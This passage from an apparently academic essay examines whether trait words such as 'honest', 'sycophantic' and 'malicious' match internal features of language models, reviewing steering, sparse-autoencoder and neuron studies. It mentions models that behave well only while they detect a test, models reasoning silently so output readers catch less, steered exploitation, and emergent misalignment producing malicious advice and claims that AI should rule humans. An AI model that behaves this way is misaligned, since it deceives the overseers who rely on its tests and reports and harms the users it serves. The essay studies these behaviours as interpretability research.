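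A real trait will match a coarse model only approximately at best. Geiger and colleagues consider a network that compares pairs correctly except for one pair of different objects, which it treats as the same. Adding this exception to the coarse model would make the match perfect. But the simpler model may explain more, since it lets us say that the network made a mistake. Likewise, "honest" may describe a language model better than "honest except about its training data", even if the longer description is always accurate.

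However, someone could excuse any failure as an approximation, so the size of the mismatch matters. In the case between A and B, a coarse model that predicts lying will increase by 0.2 per unit of T is off by 0.1, or half the predicted effect. In case B it is off by 0.2, the whole predicted effect, so knowing that T rose doesn't tell us whether lying increased. A word with the smaller error might be good enough for everyday use, but one with the larger error is not good enough for anyone who cares about lying in particular.

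### Whether coarse levels carry more causal information

In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Erik Hoel (2025) goes further and claims that coarse descriptions can carry more causal information than the detailed ones beneath them. His example is a thermostat that reads 20°C. The positions of all the particles in the room would be enough to predict the reading, but countless other arrangements would have produced it too, so the room's temperature is a better answer to what caused the reading.

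Hoel and colleagues, who published the original theory in 2013, measure this with effective information. An experimenter sets the system to each of its possible states equally often and records what it does next. Effective information is the mutual information between the state the experimenter set and the state that followed. If it is larger for a coarse description of the system than for the detailed one, Hoel and colleagues call the difference causal emergence.

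This doesn't contradict the inequality I(B;F) ≥ I(B;T), though it seems to. Under that inequality, a score calculated from features can't carry more information about behavior than the features do. To see why there is no contradiction, suppose a model has eight internal states. Seven are honest, and from any of these the model moves to one of the seven at random. The eighth is dishonest, and the model never leaves it. If an experimenter sets each of the eight states equally often, the effective information is 0.54 bits. If the experimenter groups the seven honest states into one and sets "honest" and "dishonest" equally often, the effective information is 1 bit, so the coarse description appears almost twice as informative.

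But the experimenter has also changed how often the model starts out dishonest, from one time in eight to one in two. Starting it in the eighth state half the time would give a full bit at the detailed level too. Keeping the original seven-to-one proportions would give only 0.54 bits at the coarse level. So the whole gain comes from the choice of interventions. The inequality still holds, because it applies to the two descriptions under the same distribution.

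*When the map is better than the territory* (2016) compares this to the capacity of a communication channel, which the sender reaches only by choosing the right mixture of signals. On this reading, a coarse description helps an experimenter choose the interventions that reveal the most about a system, but this gives no reason to think that the trait has causal powers beyond those of its features.

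Others have made similar criticisms of the theory. According to the survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), Dewhurst argued that Hoel's theory concerns how we explain things and does not uncover new causal powers, and that there is no empirical reason to favor a uniform distribution of interventions over any other. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that the gain vanishes if one uses the states' observed frequencies. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) makes the same point about the overall effective information, but reports gains for many other measures and several distributions, and for some individual transitions even under the observed frequencies.

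Hoel's newer theory addresses part of this criticism. It replaces effective information with more basic quantities, such as how reliably a cause produces its effect and how rarely the effect occurs without it. It also divides causation in a system among several levels instead of picking a single best one, so a trait and its features could each have some causal role. But it still treats all the states at a given level as equally likely interventions, so the objection to that choice remains.

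*Causal Geometry* (2020) accepts that the best causal model depends on which interventions are available, which seems sensible for language models. If a customer can only write instructions, and every instruction changes omission and lying together, one word is enough for that customer. A researcher who can change F1 without changing F2 needs two words. The rank-one test requires that the researcher can change the features separately, but no one has to decide how often each intervention should occur.

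### Steering outside the normal range

Researchers can set a model's activations to almost any values, including ones that no text would produce. If adding a large enough multiple of a steering vector makes a model lie, this may reveal little about why it lies in ordinary conversations. A model might also pass the rank-one test when its features are at normal levels and fail it when they are at extreme ones, or the reverse.

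One precaution is to use only values that the model reaches by itself. Researchers run the model on one input, record the value of an internal variable, and insert that value while the model processes another input. Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention. To test the dishonesty score, researchers could take F1 from a conversation where the model leaves something out and insert it into one where the model is candid.

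Each value would then be normal, but the combination might not be. Suppose that F1 and F2 are equal in every ordinary conversation. Omission and lying would then each rise by 0.2 for every unit of T in case B, as they do in case A, and researchers could distinguish the cases only by intervening artificially. A single word would predict the model's current behavior as well as two would. But further training might lower F1 and not F2. The company would then see fewer omissions and a lower dishonesty score, and might wrongly conclude that its model had also become less likely to lie.

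## Whether internal features are a better inventory than trait words

Chemists gave up phlogiston because oxygen explained burning better. Anyone who wants to replace "honest" with internal features likewise has to show that the features are an improvement on the word. Features are open to the same two complaints people make about trait words, that they lump different things together and that somebody else could have divided things up differently.

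### How a feature divides

The person training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) chooses how many features it can use, and that number affects which features it finds. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) cite an earlier example involving base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. A small SAE had one feature for base64 text, while a larger SAE had three, which responded to letters, to digits and to stretches that encode plain text. Researchers call this feature splitting. Neither SAE is necessarily wrong, just as the same animal can be called a dog or a greyhound, but the split leaves open how many base64 features the model has.

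Leask and colleagues call a list of features canonical if it is the only correct one, leaves nothing out and contains nothing that divides further. To test whether SAEs leave things out, they added features from larger SAEs to smaller ones. Most of these SAEs came from a single layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and had between 768 and 98,304 features. Some added features made the smaller SAE's copy of the activations more accurate, which showed that it had been missing something. Others made the copy worse because the smaller SAE already held the same information in another form and the added feature duplicated it.

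They then trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first to see whether those directions were sums of simpler ones, and often they were. A feature for Einstein, for example, split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. So a larger SAE both divides coarse features and combines simple ones.

The training objective explains the gluing. Training minimizes, roughly,

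loss = reconstruction error + λ × number of active features

where λ is the price of each active feature. Leask and colleagues imagine a model that represents three colors and three shapes. An SAE with six features describes a blue square by activating "blue" and "square", at a price of 2λ. An SAE with nine features, one for each combination, activates only "blue square" and pays λ. Training therefore favors the longer list, although it contains no new information. If colors and shapes vary independently, naming one of each takes log₂ 3 + log₂ 3, or about 3.17 bits, and naming one of nine combinations takes log₂ 9 bits, which is the same. By the compression test the six features are better, because they do the same work with a shorter list. With three properties of ten values each, the choice would be between 30 features and 1,000.

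The same penalty causes a fault called absorption, in which a feature fails to activate on some of the inputs it should cover. Suppose an SAE has a general feature for flattery and a narrower one for praising a user's poem. If the narrower feature's direction already includes the flattery, the SAE can activate that feature alone and reduce the penalty by λ. The general feature then doesn't activate when the model flatters a user about a poem. Researchers would probably still label it "flattery", since it responds to flattery everywhere else, but anyone who used it as a detector would miss these cases.

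Leask and colleagues conclude that the choice of dictionary size is subjective, and they advise researchers to pick whichever size suits the task. They are not sure that canonical units exist. An inventory of SAE features therefore depends partly on the researcher's purpose, much as which plants count as weeds depends on what the gardener wants to grow.

### Seven days on a circle

A feature can also span more than one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points around one circle and the months around another. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for calculations such as finding the day two days after Monday.

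Placing the days of the week on a circle takes two coordinates. If Monday is day 0 and Sunday is day 6, day d sits at the angle θ = 360° × d/7, with coordinates (cos θ, sin θ). Going forward two days turns the point by about 103°, and going forward one day from Sunday leads back to Monday, which would not happen on a straight line. Neither coordinate means much by itself. The first is the same for Tuesday and Sunday, so a researcher who measured only that direction would have a number with no sensible name.

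The 2024 paper also found that the circles represent time continuously, with the space between Monday and Tuesday corresponding to the hours between them. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) dispute this in *Spokes, not a Ring*. They steered Llama-3.1-8B around the weekday circle in equal steps, starting from an early layer. The model's output hardly changed near each weekday and changed quickly between weekdays. Mentioning a clock time moved the representation of a day by at most 6.3°, although neighboring days are 44° to 60° apart, and phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as much. Steering along the circle barely affected which hour the model predicted for a train's departure. In ordinary web text, the representations also clustered at the seven days, and the gaps between them were empty.

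So for the standard example of a multidimensional feature, researchers disagree about whether there is one continuous thing or seven separate ones. If Gupta and colleagues are right, the units inside the model match seven everyday words. That is some encouragement for everyday vocabulary, though not much for trait words, because the names of the days appear in the text that a model reads and a speaker's honesty usually does not. (Gupta and colleagues did check whether the pattern came only from the weekday names as possible outputs. When they excluded those names, it became weaker but did not disappear.)

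### The strong feature hypothesis

Few researchers doubt that models represent some concepts as directions. The strong feature hypothesis makes the much stronger claim that a model computes entirely with such features, and that each has one meaning, which a person could state without knowing the rest of the network. If the hypothesis were true, a long enough list of features would describe the model completely and give eliminativists the vocabulary they need to replace trait words.

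There are good reasons to doubt that internal features are a better inventory than trait words. The claim assumes that the world divides into simple concepts, but nobody can say whether "dog" or "greyhound" is a simple concept. Some of a network's variables may also play a role in its computation without having a meaning that shows in the text. An ordinary program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, and nobody could work out what the counter was for from the inputs that made it large without knowing the program. A feature might likewise do different things in different computations.

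A model can also have a disposition without representing it anywhere. Dennett describes a programmer who said that a rival chess program thought it should get its queen out early. The remark was true and helped predict the program's play, but the tendency came from many rules working together, and no line of code represented it. "Gets its queen out early" is much like a trait word. If a model's honesty is like this, a complete list of its features would have no entry for honesty even though the model is honest.

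### What else the argument from parts would remove

A feature is itself a coarse-graining. An SAE calculates its value from the activations h roughly as

value = max(0, w · h + b)

where w is a direction and b a constant. In a model with 4,096 numbers in each list of activations, one can change h in 4,095 independent ways without changing w · h, so the feature ignores almost everything about the state it summarizes. Its label is a human product too. Someone, or another language model, reads the texts that activate the feature most strongly and thinks of a phrase that covers them.

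If having parts were enough reason to drop "honest", we would also have to drop the Einstein feature, which has parts too. We might then have to drop the "scientist" feature, if a larger SAE splits it into physicists and chemists. We would end up with only the model's individual numbers, and nobody can say anything useful about what the model will do from those.

An eliminativist can fairly reply that they object to trait words because finer categories cut across them, so that the parts of a trait belong in different categories (premise 3), and not merely because traits have parts. The three base64 features all fall within the old one, as breeds fall within "dog", so the old feature survives. Whether finer categories cut across a category is a better test than whether it has parts, but features have to pass it too, and researchers have so far checked few of them.

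The eliminativist might also reply that the model has true parts and SAEs are bad at finding them, as the experiments on artificial data suggested. This may well be right, but then the eliminativist is asking people to give up a working vocabulary for one that doesn't exist yet. Churchland also relied on a neuroscience that nobody had completed.

The disorder among features weakens the case for splitting a word much less. In the rank-one test, the effects of F1 and F2 in case A, where dishonesty was one trait, were (0.2, 0.2) on omission and (0.2, 0.2) on lying. In case B, where it was two, they were (0.4, 0) on omission and (0, 0.4) on lying. Suppose another researcher's SAE describes the same activations with different features, so that a unit of G1 is a unit of F1 plus a unit of F2, and a unit of G2 is a unit of F1 minus a unit of F2. The effects of G1 and G2 in case A are (0.4, 0) on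 both omission and lying. In case B they are (0.4, 0.4) on omission and (0.4, −0.4) on lying. The numbers change, but the matrix with these pairs as rows still has rank one in case A and rank two in case B.

This holds in general, as long as effects are additive. If E is the table for the old features and the matrix M expresses each new feature in terms of the old ones, the new table is E × M. Multiplying by M can't raise the rank, and it leaves the rank unchanged if the old features can be recovered from the new. A researcher whose SAE is too small may therefore overlook a second trait, but can't create one by choosing odd features. Two researchers with different feature lists can agree that "sycophantic" covers two things. But to show that a word covers nothing, they would need a complete list, and Leask and colleagues give reason to think nobody has one.

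### If neurons are orderly after all

Neurons might provide a better list, because the network's design fixes their number and nobody has to pick a dictionary size. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata now estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive or negative activations) have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain obscure. On this account, many neurons that seemed to mix unrelated things first detected one thing and then expanded to others connected to it. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself".

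In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for a question about password-cracking software and for a question about the Gospels. It adds "John" in both cases, for the program John the Ripper and for the evangelist. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

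The John neuron does one thing or two, depending on whether one looks at its effects or its causes. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, acknowledge that whether a neuron represents a single concept can depend on what counts as a single concept, and Cammarata says the same of the 90% figure. Describing neurons therefore requires the same judgment that people have to make about "honest". But Tigges and colleagues can test their descriptions, which may give them an advantage over trait words. Given only a short description of a neuron, a judge model could tell passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy.

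If these findings hold up, they help the eliminativist by providing a fixed list of legible parts. A search for whatever lies behind a trait word could then be thorough, and finding nothing would be stronger evidence than it is now. The search would also have to cover the attention layers, which carry information between tokens and are not made of such neurons. But the findings don't suggest whether legible neurons would fit a word like "honest" well or divide up behavior differently.

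Even a perfect list of neurons would be a poor substitute for a trait word. The critic inneratom-ai found that the smallest Gemma 3 model must keep about 14,000 neurons active on each token for its predictions to stay almost as good, and the largest must keep about 286,000. Nobody could use a description that long to decide whether to trust a chatbot. Each neuron also belongs to only one network. In Cammarata's image models, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for particular cars. People use trait words largely to compare models, including a model with its successor, so they need terms that apply to both.

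A trait may also be readable from a model's neurons even if no single neuron represents it. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Honesty could also be spread across many neurons. In a second paper, Shone and Dunlap report that steering a model's behavior through its neurons works about as well as trained methods, but that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

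### Behavior first

So far the disagreement has been about which internal parts to use. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think that researchers who want to know what to expect of a model should not start with internal parts at all. They criticize studies that look for beliefs, desires and intentions in a model's activations by finding an internal state and checking it against a list of properties that such states should have. One such list for belief requires the state to be mostly accurate, cohere with other such states, appear across many topics and guide what the model does.

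Their main objection is that such a list is too inclusive. Philosophers distinguish believing something from accepting it, which means treating it as settled for some purpose. A defense lawyer may accept that a client is innocent and argue on that basis throughout a trial without believing it. Accepted claims also guide action, cohere and turn up across many subjects, so a probe that seems to detect one state could equally be detecting the other. Belief responds to evidence and stays the same across contexts, whereas acceptance shifts with the stakes. Telling which a model has therefore requires varying the evidence and the stakes and observing the effect.

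They also worry that probes reflect the researcher's categories. Probes on the Othello-playing model gave very different results when researchers labeled the squares "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. A probe for truth might instead track what experts widely believe, since the two coincide in most training examples.

Friedman and Duede borrow their remedy from neuroscience, where John Krakauer and others argued in 2017 that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. One has to see birds fly before asking what feathers contribute. Research on fish that sense their surroundings with weak electric fields is an example. Researchers had studied how these fish respond to signals that cover the whole body. They had to watch the fish hunt to realize that prey produce narrow signals. When they applied narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise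 have missed.

For language models, Friedman and Duede recommend varying the conversation, which includes the instructions, the tools available and how much has already been said. They cite a study by Geng and others in which models stated a view, for instance on banning single-use plastics, and then made a related choice, such as between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models had debated the subject or read about it, both their stated views and their choices shifted. Nobody had to look inside the models to learn that a long conversation can change what they do. The tests should also be severe, meaning that a model without the property would almost certainly fail:

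P(pass | property absent) ≈ 0

This suits trait words, since they are about behavior. A model that deceives its users week after week is not honest, whatever its activations show. But the argument about acceptance seems to count only against probing in a single context. Researchers could run a probe while they vary the stakes, although Friedman and Duede note that designing the data for this would be a research task in itself.

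Behavioral tests can also lack severity. If a dishonest model can recognize a test and behave well until it is over, it will probably pass, so the test is not severe. Friedman and Duede mention this problem but don't solve it, and it is one reason companies look inside their models. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model released in November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. As models do more of their reasoning silently, people who read only the output will catch less. Friedman and Duede ask people to stop treating interpretability as the only or main way to understand models, not to abandon it.

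Linguists have had a similar argument about grammar. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald answer critics of their view that grammar is a real pattern. Two critics, Nefdt and Ladyman, ask whether such patterns are in the language or in the head. They also suspect that Futrell and Mahowald have the idea backwards, because in the Game of Life complicated patterns arise from simple rules, while in Futrell and Mahowald's picture of language a fairly simple theory sits on top of a complicated mess. Futrell and Mahowald reply that beliefs are a better comparison than the Game of Life. People believe that the moon is not made of cheese without ever having thought about it, so probably nothing in the head consistently corresponds to a belief, yet beliefs are very useful for predicting what people do.

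The reply seems right, and it also applies to trait words. Dennett's criterion doesn't require anything simple underneath, and a higher-level description is more valuable when the lower level is messy. The rules of the Game of Life take three sentences, so talking about gliders mostly saves computing time, but nobody can state a language model's rules briefly. It still matters where the pattern lies, though. If flattery and agreement go together in a model's replies only because they go together in human writing, the pattern is real, but it may not last if the model is trained on different text.

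Another commentator, Millière, accepts the real-patterns view but thinks that Futrell and Mahowald underestimate interpretability, which might show exactly how a model solves a linguistic task. Futrell and Mahowald hope it will, but they expect the findings to be a matter of degree. They point out that anyone who demands a circuit that implements a rule exactly won't find one in a brain either. Applied to trait words, that standard would also rule out calling any person honest.

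Millière's optimism suggests that an internal finding should outweigh a good behavioral record when it predicts different behavior in untested situations. Suppose two models have told the truth in every test, and researchers then find that one of them does so only while a feature for "this is a test" is active. The test results don't distinguish the models, but the finding predicts that this one will lie when it takes a conversation to be real. Friedman and Duede could accept this, since only behavior in such a conversation could confirm the prediction. If researchers instead found that honesty had a dozen parts, but that this didn't affect what either model would do in any situation, they would have no reason to stop calling the models honest.

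## Sycophancy, malice and other traits under steering

Vennemeyer and colleagues steered two parts of sycophancy, flattery and false agreement, separately and found that they do affect what a model does. Other teams have run related experiments on malice, the Big Five and hundreds of other traits. Some of these experiments split a trait into parts, while others seem to show that one direction controls many behaviors. But most of the latter changed all the behaviors at once, so they could not have revealed separate parts.

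### True agreement, false agreement and praise

Vennemeyer and colleagues compared three model behaviors: repeating a user's correct claim (true agreement), repeating an incorrect one (false agreement), and complimenting the user effusively regardless of the claim (praise). The questions covered arithmetic and simple facts, such as which country a city is in, and the user was right about half the time.

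The researchers took two precautions to make the behaviors easier to identify. They kept only questions the model could answer by itself, so that ignorance couldn't explain why it agreed with an error. The right answer had to be at least 2.7 times as probable as any other and appear in at least 40 of 50 attempts. They also had the user claim to be, for example, a math professor at Caltech, so that any praise for subtracting 12 from 18 would be excessive.

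They then computed a difference-of-means direction for each behavior at each layer and compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In layers 2 to 10 of Qwen3-30B, an open model, the directions for true and false agreement had a similarity of about 0.99. This fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat after layer 30. The praise direction's similarity to each of the other two stayed below 0.2 at every layer. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed much the same pattern.

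Separate directions need not have separate effects, so the researchers also steered each one. They increased false agreement and praise, and reduced true agreement. These are the average changes across layers, in percentage points:

| Model | Behavior steered | Change in that behavior | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | False agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | True agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
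| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | False agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | True agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | False agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | True agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

The table is weaker evidence than it looks that true and false agreement are controlled separately. Before steering, the models agreed with nearly every true claim and almost no false ones, so true agreement had little room to rise and false agreement had little room to fall. If a single dial controlled both, turning it up would mainly increase false agreement, and turning it down would mainly reduce true agreement. The researchers turned false agreement up and true agreement down, so they would have seen much the same numbers with one dial as with two.

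A harder test, with 2,451 questions adapted from TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, left both behaviors room to change. Without steering, Qwen3-30B accepted a user's misinformation (false agreement) in 49.8% of its replies and agreed with a true claim (true agreement) in 6.2%. Steering toward false agreement raised false agreement by 2.9 points and true agreement by 0.1. Steering toward true agreement raised true agreement by 2.9 points and false agreement by 0.9. Steering can therefore affect one kind of agreement more than the other, but the effects are small, even though the researchers multiplied the direction by 32 instead of the earlier 4.

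They also tested longer conversations in which a user kept pressing a false assumption. Steering toward false agreement made the model give in 0.26 turns sooner, compared with 0.02 turns for steering toward true agreement. The two directions differed much less in their effect on how often the model changed sides, which rose by 0.14 with one and 0.10 with the other.

The ceiling problem doesn't affect the comparison between praise and false agreement, which matters most for the word "sycophantic". False agreement started near zero, so it had a lot of room to rise when the researchers increased praise, but it hardly changed in the Qwen models. In Llama-3.1-8B, one of the agreement behaviors changed by 7.9 points, a fifth of the change in praise, so praise and false agreement are not completely separate in that model.

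The measure of praise is a more serious weakness. The model had to complete a sentence beginning "you are" with an adjective, and a classifier rated the result. That doesn't show whether a steered model would flatter people in ordinary replies, and the two outside benchmarks test agreement rather than praise.

"Sycophantic" should still be split into two words, since each direction mainly affected its own behavior, as in the two-trait case of the rank-one test. Earlier teams could steer sycophancy as a whole because a direction computed from mixed examples overlaps with both directions. But two words may not be enough, since the study left out other behaviors that people call sycophantic, such as validating a user's feelings and accepting the user's framing of a question.

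### Whether flattery and agreement divide further

How much a model flatters depends heavily on the subject. *Sycophantic Praise* scores a reply by how far its praise exceeds what the user's contribution deserves, given what one could expect of that user. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised excessively in 41.9% of its replies about moral reasoning and 0.3% of its replies about chemistry.

Which model flatters more can depend on the subject, and a single flattery label for each model would not show this. Human labelers found excessive praise in 49.6% of GPT-5.4's replies on moral reasoning and 29.6% of Claude's. In economics, they found it in none of GPT-5.4's replies and 3.8% of Claude's.

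The models also adjust their praise very little to merit. When the researchers sorted GPT-5.4's replies by how much praise the user deserved, that amount rose about 200-fold from the lowest tenth to the highest, but the praise GPT-5.4 gave rose only about fourfold.

Despite these differences, *Sycophantic Praise* treats flattery as one expression of a broader tendency to affirm users, which also includes emotional validation. There is some support for this, since existing measures of that tendency ranked a reply with excessive praise above one without it about 76% of the time, compared with 92% for the new score. But the study didn't use steering, so it doesn't show whether flattery and validation have a common cause.

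Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, divided sycophantic agreement by motive. They put Gemma-2-9B, a fairly small open model, in 948 situations involving social pressure. They instructed it to be warm and accommodating, to seek approval or to avoid conflict, or gave it none of these instructions. From layer 14 onward, a probe distinguished the three motives perfectly. A judge model given only the replies was right 57.8% of the time.

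This doesn't establish that there are three kinds of sycophancy, because the probe might have detected which instructions the model had received. The team therefore also tried situations that suggested a motive without those instructions, and a probe was still 96.7% accurate. However, the team acknowledges that this probe may have relied on the wording of the situations.

The three motives also share a dominant direction inside the model and depend mostly on the same attention heads, the units of the model's attention layers. Of 96 heads, 26 mattered more for warmth than for the other motives, and none was specific to approval-seeking or conflict avoidance. These detailed results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that the circuitry is distinct.

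Jain and colleagues added directions for one motive at a time to a neutral run. Eight directions for approval-seeking reproduced 98% of the shift in behavior, while eight for conflict avoidance reproduced 40%. But the largest of these directions are nearly parallel for all three motives, so the team may mostly have been adding the sycophancy that the motives share. They did not test whether steering can turn one kind of sycophancy into another, so that question remains open. The judge found approval-seeking the easiest to recognize, mainly because those replies flattered the user, so this result may just reflect the division between flattery and agreement again.

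*Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2025), an earlier paper by the same authors, proposed treating sycophancy as a combination of ordinary personality traits. It compared a sycophancy direction with directions for six human traits in four small models. The sycophancy direction was closest to the one for extraversion and had little in common with those for openness, conscientiousness or emotionality. The results are preliminary and involved no steering, and the overlap could reflect style, since flattering replies are often lively. It is also undecided whether a combination of other trait words could replace "sycophantic".

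### Exploitation and deception

In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) made the most detailed attempt to separate malice into its components. They steered Llama-3.3-70B toward what psychologists call the Dark Triad of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. To find features to steer with, they had the model answer 140 questionnaire items twice, once as a ruthless manipulator and once as a kind and ethical person. They then picked three SAE features that were much more active in the ruthless answers, labeled "manipulation and control", "disregard for societal expectations" and "acting without consequences".

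The steered model read 12 short scenarios and rated its choice in each from 1 to 5, where 5 was the darkest. Its average rating rose from 1.38 to 2.15. Its willingness to report a colleague's error for personal advantage rose from 2 to 4, as did its willingness to claim credit for a team's work. Its ratings stayed at 1 in the two scenarios that tested deception, which involved letting a colleague take the blame and hiding a defect from a car buyer. In a separate game, the model advised a trusting partner which of two options to choose, and its answers never changed. Berg and Lulla suggest that exploitation and deception may depend on separate pathways.

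The evidence for this is thin because all five runs of each condition used the same two scenarios. Steering raised the overall average by 0.77 points on a five-point scale. This is reported as 10.62 standard deviations, a figure that is so large because repeated runs of one model barely differ.

Both deception scenarios also started at the bottom of the scale, where a weak push toward lying might not show. Their scores can rise, however. When Berg and Lulla told the model to be deeply Machiavellian instead of steering it, its average over the 12 scenarios reached 4.83, or 58 points out of 60. Even if both missing points were lost on the deception scenarios, each scored at least 3. The lack of change in these scenarios under steering is therefore weak evidence of a separation.

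The game provides almost none, because the Machiavellian instructions did not change the model's answers there either. When Berg and Lulla swapped the payoffs of the two options, the model kept recommending the same one, so it was not deciding whether to lie about the payoffs. When they let it explain its choice, it wrote that the choice was better for it in cases where both options gave it the same payoff.

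Some of the behaviors that did change also look like deception. Steering raised the model's willingness to leave a useful misunderstanding uncorrected, which the study counts as exploitation, from 2 to 3.6. In a separate set of moral dilemmas, it made the model willing to hide a sexually transmitted disease from a partner. Hiding a defect in a car also means withholding the truth, so it isn't clear what distinguishes the cases that changed from those that didn't.

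The case for separating exploitation from aggression is better, because Berg and Lulla also steered the three features one at a time. Steering "manipulation and control" raised exploitation without affecting aggression or callousness. Steering "acting without consequences" raised the model's willingness to retaliate for an insult from 2 to 2.4 and to ignore bullying from 1 to 2. These are small changes in single scenarios, but results like these could justify dividing a trait.

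The features' separate effects on the overall average were 0.19, 0.34 and 0.32. These add up to 0.85, a little more than the 0.77 from steering all three together, although the paper describes the combined effect as exceeding the sum. The effects on the average are therefore roughly additive, as the rank-one test assumes. Some scenarios did not follow this pattern. Retaliation, for example, reached 3.4 when all three features were raised, much higher than when any one was raised alone.

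Subtracting the features lowered the model's self-rated Machiavellianism and psychopathy but raised its self-rated narcissism. The model also endorsed pointless harm in 40% of the relevant dilemmas, up from 20%. These mixed results are hard to explain if the features control malice as a single trait.

Berg and Lulla also tried features they found by searching the labels for trait words. Raising the features labeled "narcissistic", "Machiavellian concepts" and "threats" increased the model's self-rated dark traits from 2.56 to 2.96 but did not make its choices in the scenarios darker. A feature labeled with a trait word can evidently affect little more than how a model describes itself, so searching feature labels may not find what the word refers to.

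The evidence doesn't yet settle whether "malicious" should be split into more than one trait. The features had different effects when steered separately, which favors a split, but all the results come from one model and a handful of scenarios.

### Persona vectors

Much of the evidence for treating traits as wholes comes from persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. A persona vector is a trait direction found by an automated method. Given a description of the trait, a language model writes five pairs of opposing instructions and 40 questions likely to bring the trait out. The model under study answers half the questions under both kinds of instruction, and the persona vector is the difference between the mean activations for the two sets of answers. Researchers keep the other half of the questions for testing. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied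 this method to both ends of each Big Five trait.

A judge model then scored the steered replies from 0 to 100. Adding twice the "careless" vector raised carelessness from 2.8 to 96.2, and doing the same with the "nervous" vector raised nervousness from 13.0 to 96.8. Dependability was already at 93.5, so it had almost no room to rise. Self-interest rose only from 7.7 to 20.8, which Feng and colleagues attribute to safety training.

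Feng and colleagues also combined vectors. Adding the "outgoing" and "compassionate" vectors together raised the model's scores on both extraversion and agreeableness. Subtracting "compassionate" from "outgoing" kept extraversion high but lowered agreeableness. So the two words correspond to different things in the model. But they steered each trait only as a whole, so their experiments don't show whether any of the traits is really several traits.

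Persona vectors seem to last through training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) examines OLMo-3-7B, a model whose developers have released versions from many stages of its training. It reports that vectors for four traits, taken from early in pretraining, still steered the same traits in the finished chatbot. This gives some support for treating the traits as lasting, but it isn't evidence that they have no parts, since the parts could have lasted equally well.

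*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that when the standard recipe fails to find a direction for a trait, researchers can sometimes recover one by using a vector from a related, fine-tuned version of the model. So the resistance to steering seen for self-interest, and for deception in Llama, may not mean that there is nothing to steer. The paper also argues that traits do not work like sliders, because two traits that respond to steering can interfere with each other, while traits that a model already shows by default act more like anchors.

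A trait vector's measurement can also differ from people's judgment of the trait. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) used persona vectors to predict a custom chatbot's traits from its instructions, before anyone had talked to it. The people who designed the chatbots misjudged 11 of 15 traits when their judgments were compared with the model's activations. This result alone can't show whether the designers judged their own chatbots poorly or whether, for example, the empathy vector measures something other than what people mean by "empathy".

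### Bad training that spreads

Companies often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues showed persona vectors can detect the resulting changes in character. If a shift along one direction shows which trait has become stronger, the trait word is useful for prediction, though the shift could still consist of several parts that moved together.

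In 2025 researchers reported that models fine-tuned to do one bad thing, such as writing code with hidden security flaws, began to behave badly in general. They called this emergent misalignment. Some models produced malicious advice or statements that AI should rule over humans, even though their training examples were only about code.

In *Persona features control emergent misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing a model's SAE features before and after this kind of training. They found several that seemed to represent bad characters. The most influential was a feature for toxic characters. Raising it in an ordinary model produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in a misaligned model made such answers rarer.

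This is the strongest case here for keeping a broad word like "malicious". Someone who attributed both insecure code and cruel advice to malice might have expected training on one to produce the other, while someone who thought they were unrelated would have had no reason to. The word also applied to a pattern that extended well beyond the training examples, as projectibility requires.

It is much less clear that the word refers to a single cause. Fine-tuning can change many features, and several rose here. Steering only the toxic feature is a more precise test, but this also changed a range of bad behaviors together. The rank-one test would require steering several of these features separately, as Berg and Lulla did on a small scale.

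Both sets of results could be right. Villains in novels and on internet forums tend to be cruel, greedy and reckless together, so a model might learn these traits as a bundle even if researchers can later separate them. A company could then use "malicious" to predict what careless training will do, while researchers trying to remove only the cruelty would need more specific terms. The word is worth keeping for predicting the effects of training, but it is unclear whether it names one cause.

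### The Assistant Axis

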